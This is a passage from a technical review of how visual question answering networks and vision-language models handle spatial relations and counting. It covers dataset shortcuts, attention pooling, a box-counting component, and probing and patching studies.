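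An, Lyu and Cho (2018) tested a network that can work in this way in *SARN*. It runs each cell of the image's feature map separately through a small network, together with the question, and passes the sum of the outputs to a second small network. They compared it with a Relation Network and with their own SARN, which uses attention to find the object named in the question and pairs only that object with the others. Their version of Sort-of-CLEVR also includes questions about the colours of the nearest and furthest objects. The figures are percentages, and those for nearest shape are calculated from the averages.

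| Question | No pairs | All pairs | SARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many have the same shape? | 99.3 | 100 | 99.7 |
| Shape of the nearest | 88.5 | 88.4 | 93.9 |
| Colour of the nearest | 84.9 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| Shape of the furthest | 79.3 | 90.3 | 96.3 |
| Colour of the furthest | 67.8 | 84.2 | 93.8 |

The network without pairs answers the counting questions almost perfectly. Keeping totals gives the right count in any scene, so it isn't a shortcut, but a good score on these questions doesn't show that a network can compare objects. Including them in the average makes a network look better at comparing objects than it is. The network without pairs gets 84 percent on "relational questions" overall but 68 percent on the hardest type.

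On questions about the nearest object, the network without pairs does about as well as the Relation Network, so these questions separate the two less clearly than the usual account of this dataset suggests. A likely reason is that each cell of a convolutional feature map covers some of the surrounding image, so one cell can register an object and its close neighbour together. The furthest object is usually outside that area, and the Relation Network does better on questions about it. The sum over cells could also carry enough information about objects' positions for the second network to work out some distances. A network with no explicit pairing step can therefore still compute some relations, but its score alone does not show which ones.

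### Guessing the relation from the objects

In photographs, the types of objects often predict the relation between them. Posters are usually above beds and cups are usually on tables, so a model can answer "Is the cup on the table?" from the words "cup" and "table", or from seeing the two objects anywhere in the picture.

Training on image captions does little to discourage such guesses. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, argue that people leave out of captions what seems obvious or beside the point. Someone describing a cat to the left of a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog". When people do mention a relation, they usually place the smaller or more movable object relative to the bigger one, so "a poster above a bed" is more likely than "a bed under a poster". Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1 percent of the captions in LAION-2B,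 a huge collection of web images and text, describe a spatial relation visible in the image. By comparison, 3.2 percent contain the word "black".

Pictures with unusual layouts can show whether a model is guessing. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* includes a test in which the target object is not in its usual place relative to a second object. Showing Qwen3-VL 235B sixteen solved examples before the question raised its accuracy by 12.3 points on the unusual layouts and by 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Sixteen examples are unlikely to teach a model to see where things are, so it could presumably already see the layout in some of the pictures it had got wrong. However, the examples included both usual and unusual layouts where possible, and they may have helped simply because they led the model to expect unusual ones. The 32-billion-parameter version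 gained 5.2 points on the unusual layouts, and the 8-billion-parameter version lost 3.4.

The same kind of guess can cause false alarms on building sites. Whether a machine might hit a worker depends on where the two are relative to each other. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examines two VLMs on this task and finds that they encode the spatial relation, but that the presence of both a worker and a machine outweighs it.

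A test can stop models from guessing from the objects by showing the same objects in different arrangements. What's Up, a benchmark from 2023, does this with photographs of pairs of household objects, one on, under, left of or right of the other. The four relations are equally common, so random guessing scores 25 percent. Kamath and colleagues found that versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions by comparing one vector for each, scored between 26 and 31 percent. Among VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 13B scored 61.7 percent and Qwen2-VL 7B scored 98.3 percent, while people scored 100 percent.

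The better VLMs' 98 percent doesn't show that they reason about relations, because What's Up has the same weakness as CLEVR. *Discarded or Unreachable?* (Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, 2026) measured where the objects are in the left and right photographs. The larger object, always a chair, an armchair or a table, is in the middle of the frame, and only the smaller one moves. The side of the photograph the smaller object is on gives the correct label for 101 of 102 pairs, and the remaining pair is mislabelled. A model can therefore answer "Is the pillow left of the chair?" by checking whether the pillow is in the left half of the picture. Such a model would score as well as one that compares the pillow with the chair. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou also tested ten CLIP-type models, and all ten were close to chance on left and right even though this shortcut was available.

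### When word order makes no difference

"The dog left of the man" and "the man left of the dog" contain the same words but refer to different things. A model that ignores word order can't tell the two phrases apart. How much this lowers its score depends on how often word order matters in the test.

Word order rarely matters in RefCOCOg, a popular test in which the task is to find the object in an image that a phrase describes (a *referring expression*). *Words aren't enough, their order matters* (Akula, Gella and colleagues, 2020) found in a study with people that the words without their order were enough to identify the object in 83.7 percent of the test cases. Given the words of "the brown dog beside the man in a hat" in a jumble, a reader would still probably pick the dog if it were the only one, since a man in a hat is the sort of thing people use to locate a dog. To get cases where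 the order does matter, Akula and colleagues had online workers change phrases to describe a different object.

*Visual Referring Expression Recognition* (2018) reports that two networks lost surprisingly little accuracy when trained on phrases with shuffled words, and concludes that these networks do not depend strongly on sentence structure. But the experiment shows only that a network can do well on this data without word order. A network trained on normal phrases might still make some use of it.

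Some models keep very little information about word order. Garg and Shani (2026), in *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, swapped the two objects in each of 1,280 short captions such as "cat on mat". They then trained a linear probe to tell the original captions from the swapped ones, using the single vector that CLIP produces for each caption. The probe was right 57.4 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. Even that small margin may overstate how much information about word order CLIP keeps, because the original caption is usually more plausible and the probe may partly have learned to recognise odd captions, such as "table on cup".

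Garg and Shani also found that the relation word is easy to identify from the vector at its own position in the sentence, but that the vector for the whole sentence lacks most of this information. This is a serious problem for CLIP, which compares images only with the sentence vector. It matters less for a VLM, whose language model can attend to each word while generating the answer.

### Reading depth off a flat picture

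Depth is a harder test for VLMs than left and right. In most photographs, objects farther away on the ground appear higher in the image, so a model can answer "Which is farther?" by reporting which is higher. Min, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Why Far Looks Up*, sorted the depth questions of two benchmarks by whether this rule works. In EmbSpatial-Bench, it gives the right answer for 80.9 percent of the questions and the wrong answer for 10.7 percent. In CV-Bench, the figures are 60.5 and 10.8 percent. In the remaining questions, the two objects are at nearly the same height in the image.

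The table shows accuracy, in percent, on questions where the farther object is higher in the picture and on those where it is lower.

| Model | EmbSpatial, higher | EmbSpatial, lower | CV-Bench, higher | CV-Bench, lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 54.7 | 32.6 | 75.5 | 55.4 |
| after 2 million spatial examples | 60.9 | 24.0 | 62.0 | 53.8 |
| NVILA-Lite 2B | 49.0 | 27.1 | 74.4 | 40.0 |
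| after 2 million spatial examples | 60.7 | 41.1 | 97.2 | 93.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 73.3 | 41.7 | 98.1 | 90.8 |

Every model does better on questions where the height rule works than on those where it fails. Extra training on spatial questions nearly closed this gap for NVILA-Lite on CV-Bench, but on EmbSpatial-Bench it made Qwen2.5-VL better where the rule works and worse where it fails. A higher overall score on EmbSpatial-Bench would therefore partly reflect heavier reliance on height.

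Photographs contain other depth cues, such as size and overlap, so Min and colleagues also rendered scenes inside a tunnel, where objects can be on the floor, walls or ceiling and height does not indicate distance. Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave the right answer an average probability of 0.776 when the farther object was higher and 0.360 when it was lower. Two later studies examined the internal representations of such models. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the correct depth order is present in the model's visual representations even when its answer follows the misleading cue. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) links answers that follow the height rule to the codes for vertical position in the image.

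*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash on rendered scenes with five relations: closer, taller, touching, between, and whether an object fits through a gap. Each relation has an obvious cue in the flat image, and the cue is right for exactly half of the statements. In one scene, a pink cube measures 1.12 units on the ground and the gap between two other objects measures 1.85, so the cube fits. But the cube is nearer the camera, so in the image it is 132 pixels wide and the gap is only 60. All three models answered that the cube does not fit.

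With reasoning effort set low, the models were 18 to 37 points more accurate when the cue was right than when it was wrong. This *shortcut gap* could also arise because the statements with a wrong cue are harder for some other reason, which is a real concern for "between" and "touching". Where the touching cue was wrong, a third object always hid the point of contact. Without these two relations, the gaps shrink to between 7 and 29 points. For "fits", adjusting for the difficulty of the scenes left gaps of 24 to 56 points at the medium level. When the cue was wrong, GPT-5.5 got only 33 percent of the "fits" questions right, worse than guessing, and 57 percent with more reasoning effort.

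The models can apply the relations correctly when they are given the layout. When Dan replaced the picture with the objects' ground coordinates and exact definitions of the relations, they answered 99 to 100 percent of the questions correctly. Their errors come from working out the layout from the picture. Not every visual cue misled them, though. They did not rate an object as closer because it covered more pixels, and when Dan put objects on pedestals so that height in the picture was misleading, the three models together got 47 of 48 answers right.

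On the photographs in CV-Bench, the models answered 95 to 98 percent of the depth questions correctly. In 88 of the 600 questions (15 percent), the object lower in the picture is the farther one, and these questions account for 60 to 82 percent of each model's mistakes.

### The objection that people use the same cues

People also use height in the picture to judge distance, and this works well for objects standing on the same visible ground. Even in Dan's artificial scenes, the cues for "taller", "touching", "between" and "fits" agree with the truth 82 to 99 percent of the time if the objects are placed at random, so a model that relies on them would usually be right.

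People don't fully correct for perspective either. Dan had the models draw overhead maps of the scenes and measured how far each map corrected for perspective, on a scale from 0 (a copy of the picture) to 1 (the true layout). In older experiments with real scenes, people scored around 0.5. On the medium scenes, Opus 5.5 scored 0.60, Gemini 0.07 and GPT-5.5 about zero. By this measure, Opus 5.5 corrects for perspective about as well as people do, and the other two do much worse. The comparison is loose because no people took the CueClash test, and judging a real scene is easier than judging a picture of one.

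Using a cue is a fault only when a model relies on it more than its accuracy justifies. Dan checked this on CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer to a third. Distance in the picture is a fair guide to the right answer, with a correlation of 0.60, but its correlation with GPT-5.5's answers was higher, at 0.79. On the depth questions, the models' answers correlated with height only slightly more strongly (0.73 to 0.75) than the right answers did (0.71), so the models relied on height roughly as much as they should.

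The objection also applies only to cues that carry some information about the relation. An object's height in the picture is fallible evidence of its distance. But knowing that the scene contains a cube doesn't help determine which cube is behind the cylinder, and a worker and a machine in the same photograph may be two metres apart or fifty. People don't seem to need shortcuts based on such uninformative cues. They were right 96 percent of the time on CLEVR's questions about whether two objects share an attribute, where the networks in the original paper did no better than chance.

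## Counting by pooling attention over a class of objects

To answer "How many cats are there?", a network has to pick out the cats and then determine how many there are. Soft attention picks them out with its weights, but the classifier then has to get the number from a single averaged vector. In the simplest case, averaging loses the number. In a real picture, the split of attention weight between the objects and the background can preserve some information about the number, and a network that uses this information can get a count right without telling one object from another.

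### How averaging loses the number

Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2018), in *Learning to Count Objects in Natural Images for Visual Question Answering*, explain the loss with two images. One shows a single cat on a clean background, and the other consists of two copies of that image side by side. A detector finds one cat in the first and two in the second. The cats are identical, so all three boxes have the same feature vector $v$ and get the same attention score. Softmax makes the weights in each image sum to one, which gives the single cat a weight of 1 and each of the two cats a weight of 0.5:

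$$1 \cdot v = v, \qquad 0.5\,v + 0.5\,v = v$$

The classifier receives the same vector for both images, so it has to give the same answer. Ten identical cats with a weight of 0.1 each would also produce that vector. The same is true for any other method that makes the weights sum to one.

More rounds of attention, as in Yang and colleagues' two-round network, don't solve this counting problem. A region's score depends only on its own features and the query, so two identical cats get equal scores in every round, and no round can select one and leave the other for later. Computing several sets of attention weights in parallel has the same limitation.

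Another option is to drop the requirement that the weights sum to one and let each region have its own weight between 0 and 1. The pooled vector is then a sum. If a cat's feature vector is (2, 6), three ways of pooling give:

| Pooling | One cat | Two cats | Ten cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| average | (2, 6) | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |
| maximum | (2, 6) | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |
| sum | (2, 6) | (4, 12) | (20, 60) |

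The sum preserves the count, but only as a factor that scales every feature. The classifier would have to learn that (4, 12) means two cats rather than one of some other object. Zhang and colleagues think this is unreasonable to expect because neural networks are sensitive to the scale of their inputs. They also cite *Tips and Tricks for Visual Question Answering*, where separate weights did not improve counting and made the other answers slightly worse.

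That objection applies to summing the raw features. The network without pairs that An and colleagues tested processes each region's features before summing them, and it counted almost perfectly on Sort-of-CLEVR. Zhang (2019) explains in *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks* that such a network can in principle approximate any function that ignores the order of the objects. Counting cats is one such function, because the processing step only has to output a 1 for every cat.

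Averaging can also make a count wrong when the attention is on the right objects. In *Knowing Where to Look*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2018) examined the attention weights of two leading networks on VQA v2. In their three examples, of motorcycles, vehicles and clocks, both networks put their weight on several of the right objects but answered "1". We would expect this if the average of several similar vehicles looks like one vehicle. Because the three pictures were hand-picked, we can't infer from them how often this happens.

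### How the spread of attention can restore it

The cat example assumes that the background gets no weight. Softmax never gives a region a weight of exactly zero, and an image has many background regions, so their weights can add up to a sizeable part of the total. The background's share shrinks as the number of objects grows.

Here is an illustration with made-up weights, not a result from any experiment. Take a grid of 196 positions in which every object fills one position. Before softmax divides by the total, a position with an object has a weight of 100 and a background position has a weight of 1. With $N$ objects, the share of attention on the objects is

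$$s = \frac{100N}{100N + 196 - N}$$

| Objects | Weight on objects | Weight on background | Attended share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 195 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 200 | 194 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 400 | 192 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 800 | 188 | 0.81 |

If the objects all have the feature vector $v_o$ and the background has $v_b$, the averaged vector is $s\,v_o + (1-s)\,v_b$, where $s$ is the share of the weight that falls on the objects. A feature that is 1 for cats and 0 for background would then average to $s$. A classifier can learn to map 0.34 to "1" and 0.51 to "2", and it would be right on tidy data.

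Large counts are harder to tell apart than small ones. Going from one object to two raises the share by 0.17, but going from seven to eight raises it by only 0.02. A disturbance of 0.02 would be enough to confuse seven with eight but wouldn't matter much for small numbers.

Sharper attention makes this worse. If an object's weight is 1,000 instead of 100, the share starts at 0.84 for one object and reaches 0.98 for eight, so all the counts fall within a narrow range. With a weight of 10, the share runs from 0.05 to 0.30 and is nearly proportional to the number of objects. But the features of a single cat then make up only 5 percent of the average, which makes a question about its colour harder to answer. A network that has to answer both kinds of question with one set of weights faces a conflict, because counting works better with flatter attention and identifying colour works better with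 sharper attention.

The share also depends on how well each object matches the question. Two half-hidden cats with a weight of 50 each give a share of 100/294, or 0.34, the same as one clearly visible cat.

### Number and area

The share is closer to a measure of area than of number, because a real object can cover more than one position of the grid. If one cat covers two positions, the weight on cats is 200 and the share is 0.51, the same as for two small cats. A cat that fills a quarter of the picture covers 49 positions and gets a share of 0.97, more than eight small cats would.

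On ordinary data, the number of objects is correlated to some extent with the share of the picture they cover, since eight sheep usually cover more of a picture than one sheep photographed from the same distance. This makes the share a usable shortcut for counting, but it fails when the camera moves closer, which increases the share without adding objects. A network might learn to correct for this using the features, because a patch of fur from a close-up has different features from a whole cat in the distance, but it couldn't make the correction from the share alone.

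Object proposals remove the effect of size, because each box contributes one vector regardless of its size. But detectors often draw several boxes around the same object, so a cat with two boxes counts twice. The number of background boxes can also vary, since the detector from Anderson and colleagues produces between 10 and 100 boxes per image. With the weights used above, one cat among 36 boxes has a share of 0.74, nearly the same as the 0.76 for three cats among 100 boxes.

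Some kinds of averaging keep number separate from area. In *MoVie*, Nguyen, Goswami and Chen (2020) built a counter that uses the question to adjust the features at each grid position, then takes a plain average over all positions, without attention weights. Because the number of positions is fixed, this average is the sum divided by a constant, so it preserves information about the number of objects.

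The counter was trained on images 800 pixels along the shorter side and tested on smaller versions. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

| Shorter side in the test | Grid shrinks with the image | Blank padding keeps the grid the same size |
|---|---|---|
| 800 pixels | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| 600 pixels | 36.0 | 57.3 |
| 400 pixels | 22.1 | 53.9 |

If this counter relied on the fraction of the grid that the objects cover, halving the image's width and height should have hurt it more when padding kept the grid at full size than when the grid shrank with the image. That fraction falls to a quarter of its original value with padding and stays the same without it. But the counter lost only 4.5 points with padding, and more without it.

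The results fit a counter that produces a response of roughly fixed size for each object. Halving the width and height of the grid leaves a quarter of the positions, so the average of those responses is about four times too high. Confirming this would require checking that the wrong answers were too large, which accuracy scores don't show. If the explanation is right, the counter's output depends on the size of the grid rather than the area of the objects.

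### A component that counts boxes

Zhang and colleagues concluded that a network should count from the attention weights themselves, before the averaging. They built a component that does this and can be added to an existing attention network. It takes the ten boxes with the highest attention scores and converts each score separately into a weight between 0 and 1. Background boxes with weights near zero add almost nothing to the count, however many there are.

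Adding up the weights would be enough if every box showed a different object, but several boxes can show the same one, so the component has to remove duplicates. It uses a table of pairs of boxes to do this, because overlap is a property of pairs. Suppose three boxes are relevant, each with a weight of 1. Boxes 1 and 2 both lie exactly on the same cat, and box 3 is on another cat. The weights add up to 3, but the right answer is 2.

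The component multiplies the list of weights $a$ by itself to get a matrix $A$, with one entry for each ordered pair of boxes. It also computes a distance for each pair, equal to 1 minus the *intersection over union*, which is the area both boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The distance is 0 for identical boxes and 1 for boxes that don't touch:

$$A = aa^{\mathsf T} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D = \begin{pmatrix} 0&0&1\\0&0&1\\1&1&0 \end{pmatrix}$$

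We can read $A$ as a network in which every relevant box has a link to itself and to every other relevant box. With $V$ relevant boxes there are $V^2$ links, so the number of boxes is the square root of the number of links. Here that is $\sqrt{9} = 3$, which still counts the first cat twice.

Multiplying $A$ by $D$ entry by entry deletes the links between duplicates, along with each box's link to itself. Four links remain, joining boxes 1 and 2 to box 3 in both directions. Two of the four are superfluous, because the first cat has two boxes. To find such cases, the component compares the rows of the matrix. Rows 1 and 2 are the same, so those boxes must show the same object, and each gets a scaling factor of ½. Box 3 has a row of its own and a factor of 1. Scaling every link by the factors of both its ends, and then putting back each box's link to itself, gives

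$$C = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & 0 & \tfrac12\\ 0 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{count} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}} = \sqrt{4} = 2$$

Each link on the diagonal has the same box at both ends, but the component scales it by that box's factor only once. Scaling it twice would make the diagonal ¼, ¼ and 1, and the count would be $\sqrt{3.5}$, or about 1.87.

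Real boxes rarely coincide exactly, and real weights are rarely 0 or 1, so the component passes the weights and distances through adjustable curves, which begin as straight lines and change shape during training. The curves never decrease, and they always leave 0 and 1 unchanged, so the component still counts exactly in the ideal cases. If the two boxes on the first cat have an intersection over union of 0.8, the untrained component gives a count of 2.19. It passes this on as a score of 0.81 for "2" and 0.19 for "3", and it lowers the scores when many of the weights and distances are close to one half. It considers only ten boxes, so it can't count past ten.

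Zhang and colleagues added the component to an attention network and tested it on VQA v2. Sodhani and Pahuja (2018) reimplemented the system from the published description in *Reproducibility Report for Learning To Count Objects In Natural Images*. All figures are percentages.

| Questions | Original, without | Original, with | Replication, without | Replication, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number questions, test set | 46.60 | 51.39 | 43.76 | 47.59 |
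| "How many" questions, validation set | 51.69 | 57.03 | 50.13 | 54.65 |
| "How many", both images of a pair right | 20.02 | 26.63 | 18.48 | 24.18 |

The replication has lower scores throughout but similar gains. Sodhani and Pahuja trained for 30 passes through the data instead of 100, which may explain some of the difference. In the original tests, accuracy on the other kinds of question hardly changed.

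The last row reports the hardest test, because a network gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images in one of VQA v2's pairs. Always giving the most common number earns no credit on such a pair. The component raised the score on this measure by 6.6 points, more than on the others, so it evidently does more than learn the answer frequencies better. Even with the component, the network failed on almost three quarters of the pairs.

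Zhang and colleagues blame inaccurate attention and badly placed boxes for much of the remaining error. They had also trained the component on artificial boxes with known amounts of noise, and the curves it learned on VQA v2 resembled those from the noisy versions. They also tested *non-maximum suppression*, the usual way to delete overlapping boxes, but counting the remaining boxes did not improve on the plain attention network. The procedure either keeps or deletes a box, so a small change in an attention weight usually doesn't change the count, and training gets little guidance on how to adjust the weights.

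### Counting the class instead of the related objects

The component counts whatever the attention selects. To answer "How many cubes are left of the sphere?", the attention would have to give high weights to the cubes on the left and low weights to the rest. The standard calculation can't do this reliably because a box's score depends only on its own contents and the question, which is also why extra rounds don't help with counting. Two identical cubes on either side of the sphere get the same score, so the attention selects the whole class.

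Li and colleagues observed this in both of the networks they examined. The box features did not include the boxes' positions, and on questions involving several objects the networks often attended to the wrong laptop or person. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with examples but do not measure how common it is.

Better evidence comes from TallyQA, a dataset of counting questions with separate test sets for simple questions and for complex ones that need more reasoning. "How many dogs are there?" would be simple, and "How many dogs are on the sofa?" complex. Nguyen and colleagues list the accuracy of several systems, in percent:

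| System | Simple | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAN, a general VQA network | 56.5 | 49.1 |
| Counting component of Zhang and colleagues | 70.5 | 50.9 |
| TallyQA's own counter, comparing object boxes only with each other | 69.4 | 51.8 |
| TallyQA's own counter, also comparing them with the background | 71.8 | 56.2 |

The system with the counting component beats the general network by 14 points on simple questions and by less than two on complex ones. The two systems use different image features, so the 14 points can't all be attributed to the component, but better features should have helped with the complex questions too. Comparing objects with their surroundings adds 4.4 points on complex questions and 2.4 on simple ones. Counting the selected boxes well is of little use if the network has selected all the dogs and the question is about the ones on the sofa.

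Counting a whole class is sometimes valid even when the question mentions a relation, as in Sort-of-CLEVR's same-shape questions. The answer to "How many other things share the cube's shape?" is always the number of cubes minus one, so a network can attend to all the cubes, count them and subtract one. This method becomes a shortcut if the network infers the number of cubes from the share of the image it attends to, because moving the camera closer would then change the answer.

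This exact wording would be pointless in CLEVR, because "the cube" is acceptable only if there is exactly one cube, and the answer would then always be 0. A sensible version would be "How many other things are the same shape as the red cube?" Since the question names the class, a network could count the cubes and subtract one without finding the red one.

CLEVR's templates appear to block this version. *CLEVR Question Generation*, the documentation for the program that writes the questions, describes a constraint that keeps a blank in a template empty to prevent questions that give away their own answers, such as "What size is the big thing left of the sphere?" CLEVR's first author posted a version of the program on GitHub, under the name jcjohnson, in which this constraint discards any question whose shape blank contains a word other than "thing". CLEVR's same-shape questions seem to result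 from such a constraint, since they ask about "the brown object" or "the large gray thing" without naming its shape.

A network therefore has to find the brown object and recognise its shape to determine what to count. But the constraint doesn't force it to compare that object with the others, because if the object is a cube, the network can again count the cubes and subtract one.

For spatial relations, the same code makes counting the class a poor strategy. It treats "How many cubes are left of the sphere?" as trivial if all the cubes are on the left, because the relation then makes no difference. It limits trivial cases to about a tenth of the possible ways to fill in that step, which is more lenient than the CLEVR paper's account of rejecting degenerate questions. In the rest, at least one cube is not on the left, so counting every cube gives too high a number. Questions people ask about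 photographs have no such limit. If people ask how many dogs are on the sofa, it may well be because all the dogs in the picture are on it.

### Whether trained networks use the spread

No published study seems to show directly that a trained VQA network gets its counts from the spread of attention. The calculation with 196 positions shows that the spread can contain information about the count, and a classifier could learn to use it. Li and colleagues compared attention weights with answers but did not test whether changing the weights changed the answers, and in their examples the number had been lost.

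The averaged vector still contains some information about number. In the experiments on VQA v2, the attention network without the counting component answered 20 percent of the "how many" pairs correctly. If the vector contained nothing about number, the network should have answered far fewer correctly. This is also evidence against Zhang's strong claim that counting questions are virtually impossible for such networks to answer.

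The spread of attention and the box features are both possible sources of this information. Anderson and colleagues trained their detector on singular and plural classes, such as "tree" and "trees", so the features of a single box can indicate that it contains more than one object. The general look of a scene may also help, since a crowded field is unlikely to contain only two sheep.

CLEVR's original networks didn't use object boxes, so box features can't explain why soft attention raised their counting score by ten points. The gain could come from using the spread of attention, or only from learning to tell an empty class from a non-empty one, which would help with every question whose answer is 0.

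Later models don't reduce the image to one averaged vector, but they can still be bad at counting. In *Seeing past words*, Parcalabescu, Gatt and colleagues (2020) found signs that three pretrained models failed to tell individual objects apart, and the ones they trained on even counts failed on odd counts. VLMs compute softmax averages in each attention layer, but their visual tokens usually contain information about position, so two identical cats no longer have identical vectors. The argument about the two cats can't settle whether VLMs use the spread, because that depends on their internal circuits.

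A simple, direct test of the older networks would be to change only the weight on the background, leaving the objects and their features alone. In the illustration, two objects have a share of 0.51. Doubling the weight of each background position lowers this to 200/588, or 0.34, which is the share for one object. A network that counts by the spread should then change its answer from "2" to "1", although nothing in the picture has changed.

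## What probes and interventions show inside the networks

Two networks can give the same answer but compute it in different ways, so some researchers look inside the network to see how it computes the answer. They mostly use linear probes and *activation patching*, which means replacing part of a network's internal state to see whether the output changes.

Nearly all the networks studied this way are transformers. A transformer has one vector for each token (a patch of the image or a piece of a word) and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information between tokens. A probe takes a token's vector $h$ at one layer and picks the answer $c$ with the highest score:

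$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_c\,(w_c \cdot h + b_c)$$

Researchers fit the weights $w_c$ and $b_c$ on examples with known answers and leave the network unchanged. If the probe works on new examples, the vector contains the information, but the network may not use it.

A probe can also take a shortcut. *Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) warns that on simple synthetic pictures, a linear probe can count with over 99 percent accuracy before the model has processed the image at all. The probe may be relying on the total black area. The paper's own test pictures show black dots with a radius of 4 pixels on white, so each dot covers about 50 pixels, and dividing the number of black pixels by 50 gives the count. A linear probe can learn that division even if nothing in the network distinguishes one dot from another.

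Patching starts with two runs of the network, on a source image and a target image. The researcher copies the source's vector for token $i$ at layer $l$ into the target run,

$$h^{\,l}_{\text{target},\,i} \leftarrow h^{\,l}_{\text{source},\,i}$$

and lets the remaining layers finish. If the source has five dots, the target has three and the answer changes from 3 to 5, the copied vector carried information that the later layers used. Patching does not reveal how the network obtained that information. The answer would change in the same way if the network had measured the black area.

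A third method, the *attention knockout*, stops some tokens from reading others. It can mislead because it shows what a network can do without, which may differ from what the network normally does. In *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) stopped the last token of Qwen3-VL-4B from reading the image, and the model named objects as accurately as before. But when they left attention alone and patched the question's words with vectors from a different picture, the answer still followed the original image 97 percent of the time on natural photographs. The model normally reads the object from the image, and uses information in the question's words when that route is blocked.

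### A vision transformer that counts perfectly

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and interventions on a 12-layer *vision transformer*, a network with one token per image patch and an extra CLS token, which a classifier uses to predict the answer. They fine-tuned it to count from 1 to 10 black shapes, and it reached 100 percent accuracy on training and test images. The shapes were squares filling one patch and rectangles filling three. Three squares cover the same area as one rectangle, so the network can't have been simply adding up black patches.

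One of their image pairs shows a square and a rectangle in the first image and only the square in the second. In the early layers, copying the rectangle's vectors into the second image changed the answer from 1 to 2. This is expected, because it is almost the same as drawing the rectangle. In the middle layers, copying the square's vector also changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the square is in both images. By then the square's vector contained information about the rest of the image, and the network was using it.

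The probes, which tried to read the total from a single token, gave a very different picture:

| Token and layers | Can a probe read the total? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| object, middle layers | only roughly | yes |
| object, final layers | yes, over 90% | no |
| CLS, middle layers | yes, about 90% | no |
| CLS, final layers | yes, over 90% | yes |

Someone with only a probe would have located the count in the final-layer object tokens, where it has no effect on the answer.

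Tests on images with more objects show that the middle-layer tokens don't contain the exact total either. Huang and Chang took an image with one rectangle and two squares, and copied the rectangle's vectors into an image of the rectangle alone. The answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. When the source image had three squares, the answer also rose only to 2. Copying one of the squares' vectors as well raised it to 3 for a couple of layers. Each token seems to add some evidence that there are other objects, and the CLS token probably combines this evidence. Huang and Chang offer a similar account, which they call preliminary.

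### Where a vision-language model gets its number

VLMs are much worse at this task. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the main model in *Counting Circuits*, counted one to ten black dots correctly 76.12 percent of the time and coloured polygons 53.74 percent of the time. Its accuracy on generated photographs of animals, cars and people was 73.48 percent, close to its accuracy on dots. Most of its mistakes were small, and 96 percent of its answers for dots were within one of the correct count.

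Che and colleagues made 100 pairs of dot pictures that differed in the number of dots but otherwise had the same layout, and patched one group of tokens at a time. Through layer 14 of 28, copying the image tokens usually made the model give the other picture's answer. From layer 15 this effect fell sharply, while the effect of copying the last token of the prompt, a marker that opens the model's turn, rose to a peak at layer 23. Copying the words of the question made almost no difference. Che and colleagues call layers 15 to 22 a handover from the image to the text. They found the same handover in InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, but not in the older LLaVA-1.5, which got only 24 percent of the dot pictures right.

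Che and colleagues then patched the attention heads one by one. Of the 784 heads, 43 (5.5 percent) scored above 0.05 on their measure of how much a head shifts the model towards the other answer. The strongest scored 0.80, but many were barely above 0.05, so the count depends a good deal on the threshold. Some of these heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, read from the image. Others, in layer 26, attend mainly to text, and the researchers could translate the output of these heads into words. One of them gave the right digit 77 percent of the time.

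This shows where the number passes through the model, but not how the model computes it. A picture with more dots also has more black area, so a model that estimated the area would show the same handover. Testing the model on pairs of pictures with equal black areas but different numbers of dots would distinguish counting from estimating area.

Che and colleagues also trained a probe on the average of the object tokens' vectors, without the background. Averaging hides the number of identical dots, so the probe could not succeed by adding them up. Its accuracy was low in the early layers and climbed steeply between layers 15 and 23, which means that the object tokens contained information about the total by then. Che and colleagues take the timing as support for the handover. The result also looks like another case of what Huang and Chang found, since the count becomes readable in these tokens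 just as patching them stops having an effect.

### Fine-tuning on dots and polygons

In *Counting Circuits*, Che and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 8,000 pictures of dots and polygons. They added a penalty that pulls attention in the layers they had identified towards the objects, and they sharpened the attention of the counting heads. The table shows how Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy, in percent, changed as each step was added. The last column is the average of three general benchmarks, MMMU, RealWorldQA and MathVista.

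| Training | Generated photos | PixMo-Count (real photos) | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.48 | 58.79 | 58.05 |
| ordinary fine-tuning | 79.78 | 61.67 | 59.08 |
| with the attention penalty | 82.34 | 63.32 | 59.45 |
| with sharper counting heads | 84.83 | 64.15 | 59.59 |

The full method gains 8.36 points on average on the two counting tests and 1.54 on the general benchmarks. Ordinary fine-tuning, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals, accounts for 4.59 and 1.03 of those points, respectively.

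Surprisingly, training on counting dots helped the model with general questions. As a control, Che and colleagues trained the same model to name colours and shapes, and its general score fell by 0.3 points. They conclude that counting trains components that other kinds of reasoning also use, and they found that counting shares over a third of its most important heads with such tasks. But each picture in the control had only one object, so the benefit may simply have come from practice with several objects at once, whether or not the model counted them.

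### When a probe counts better than the model

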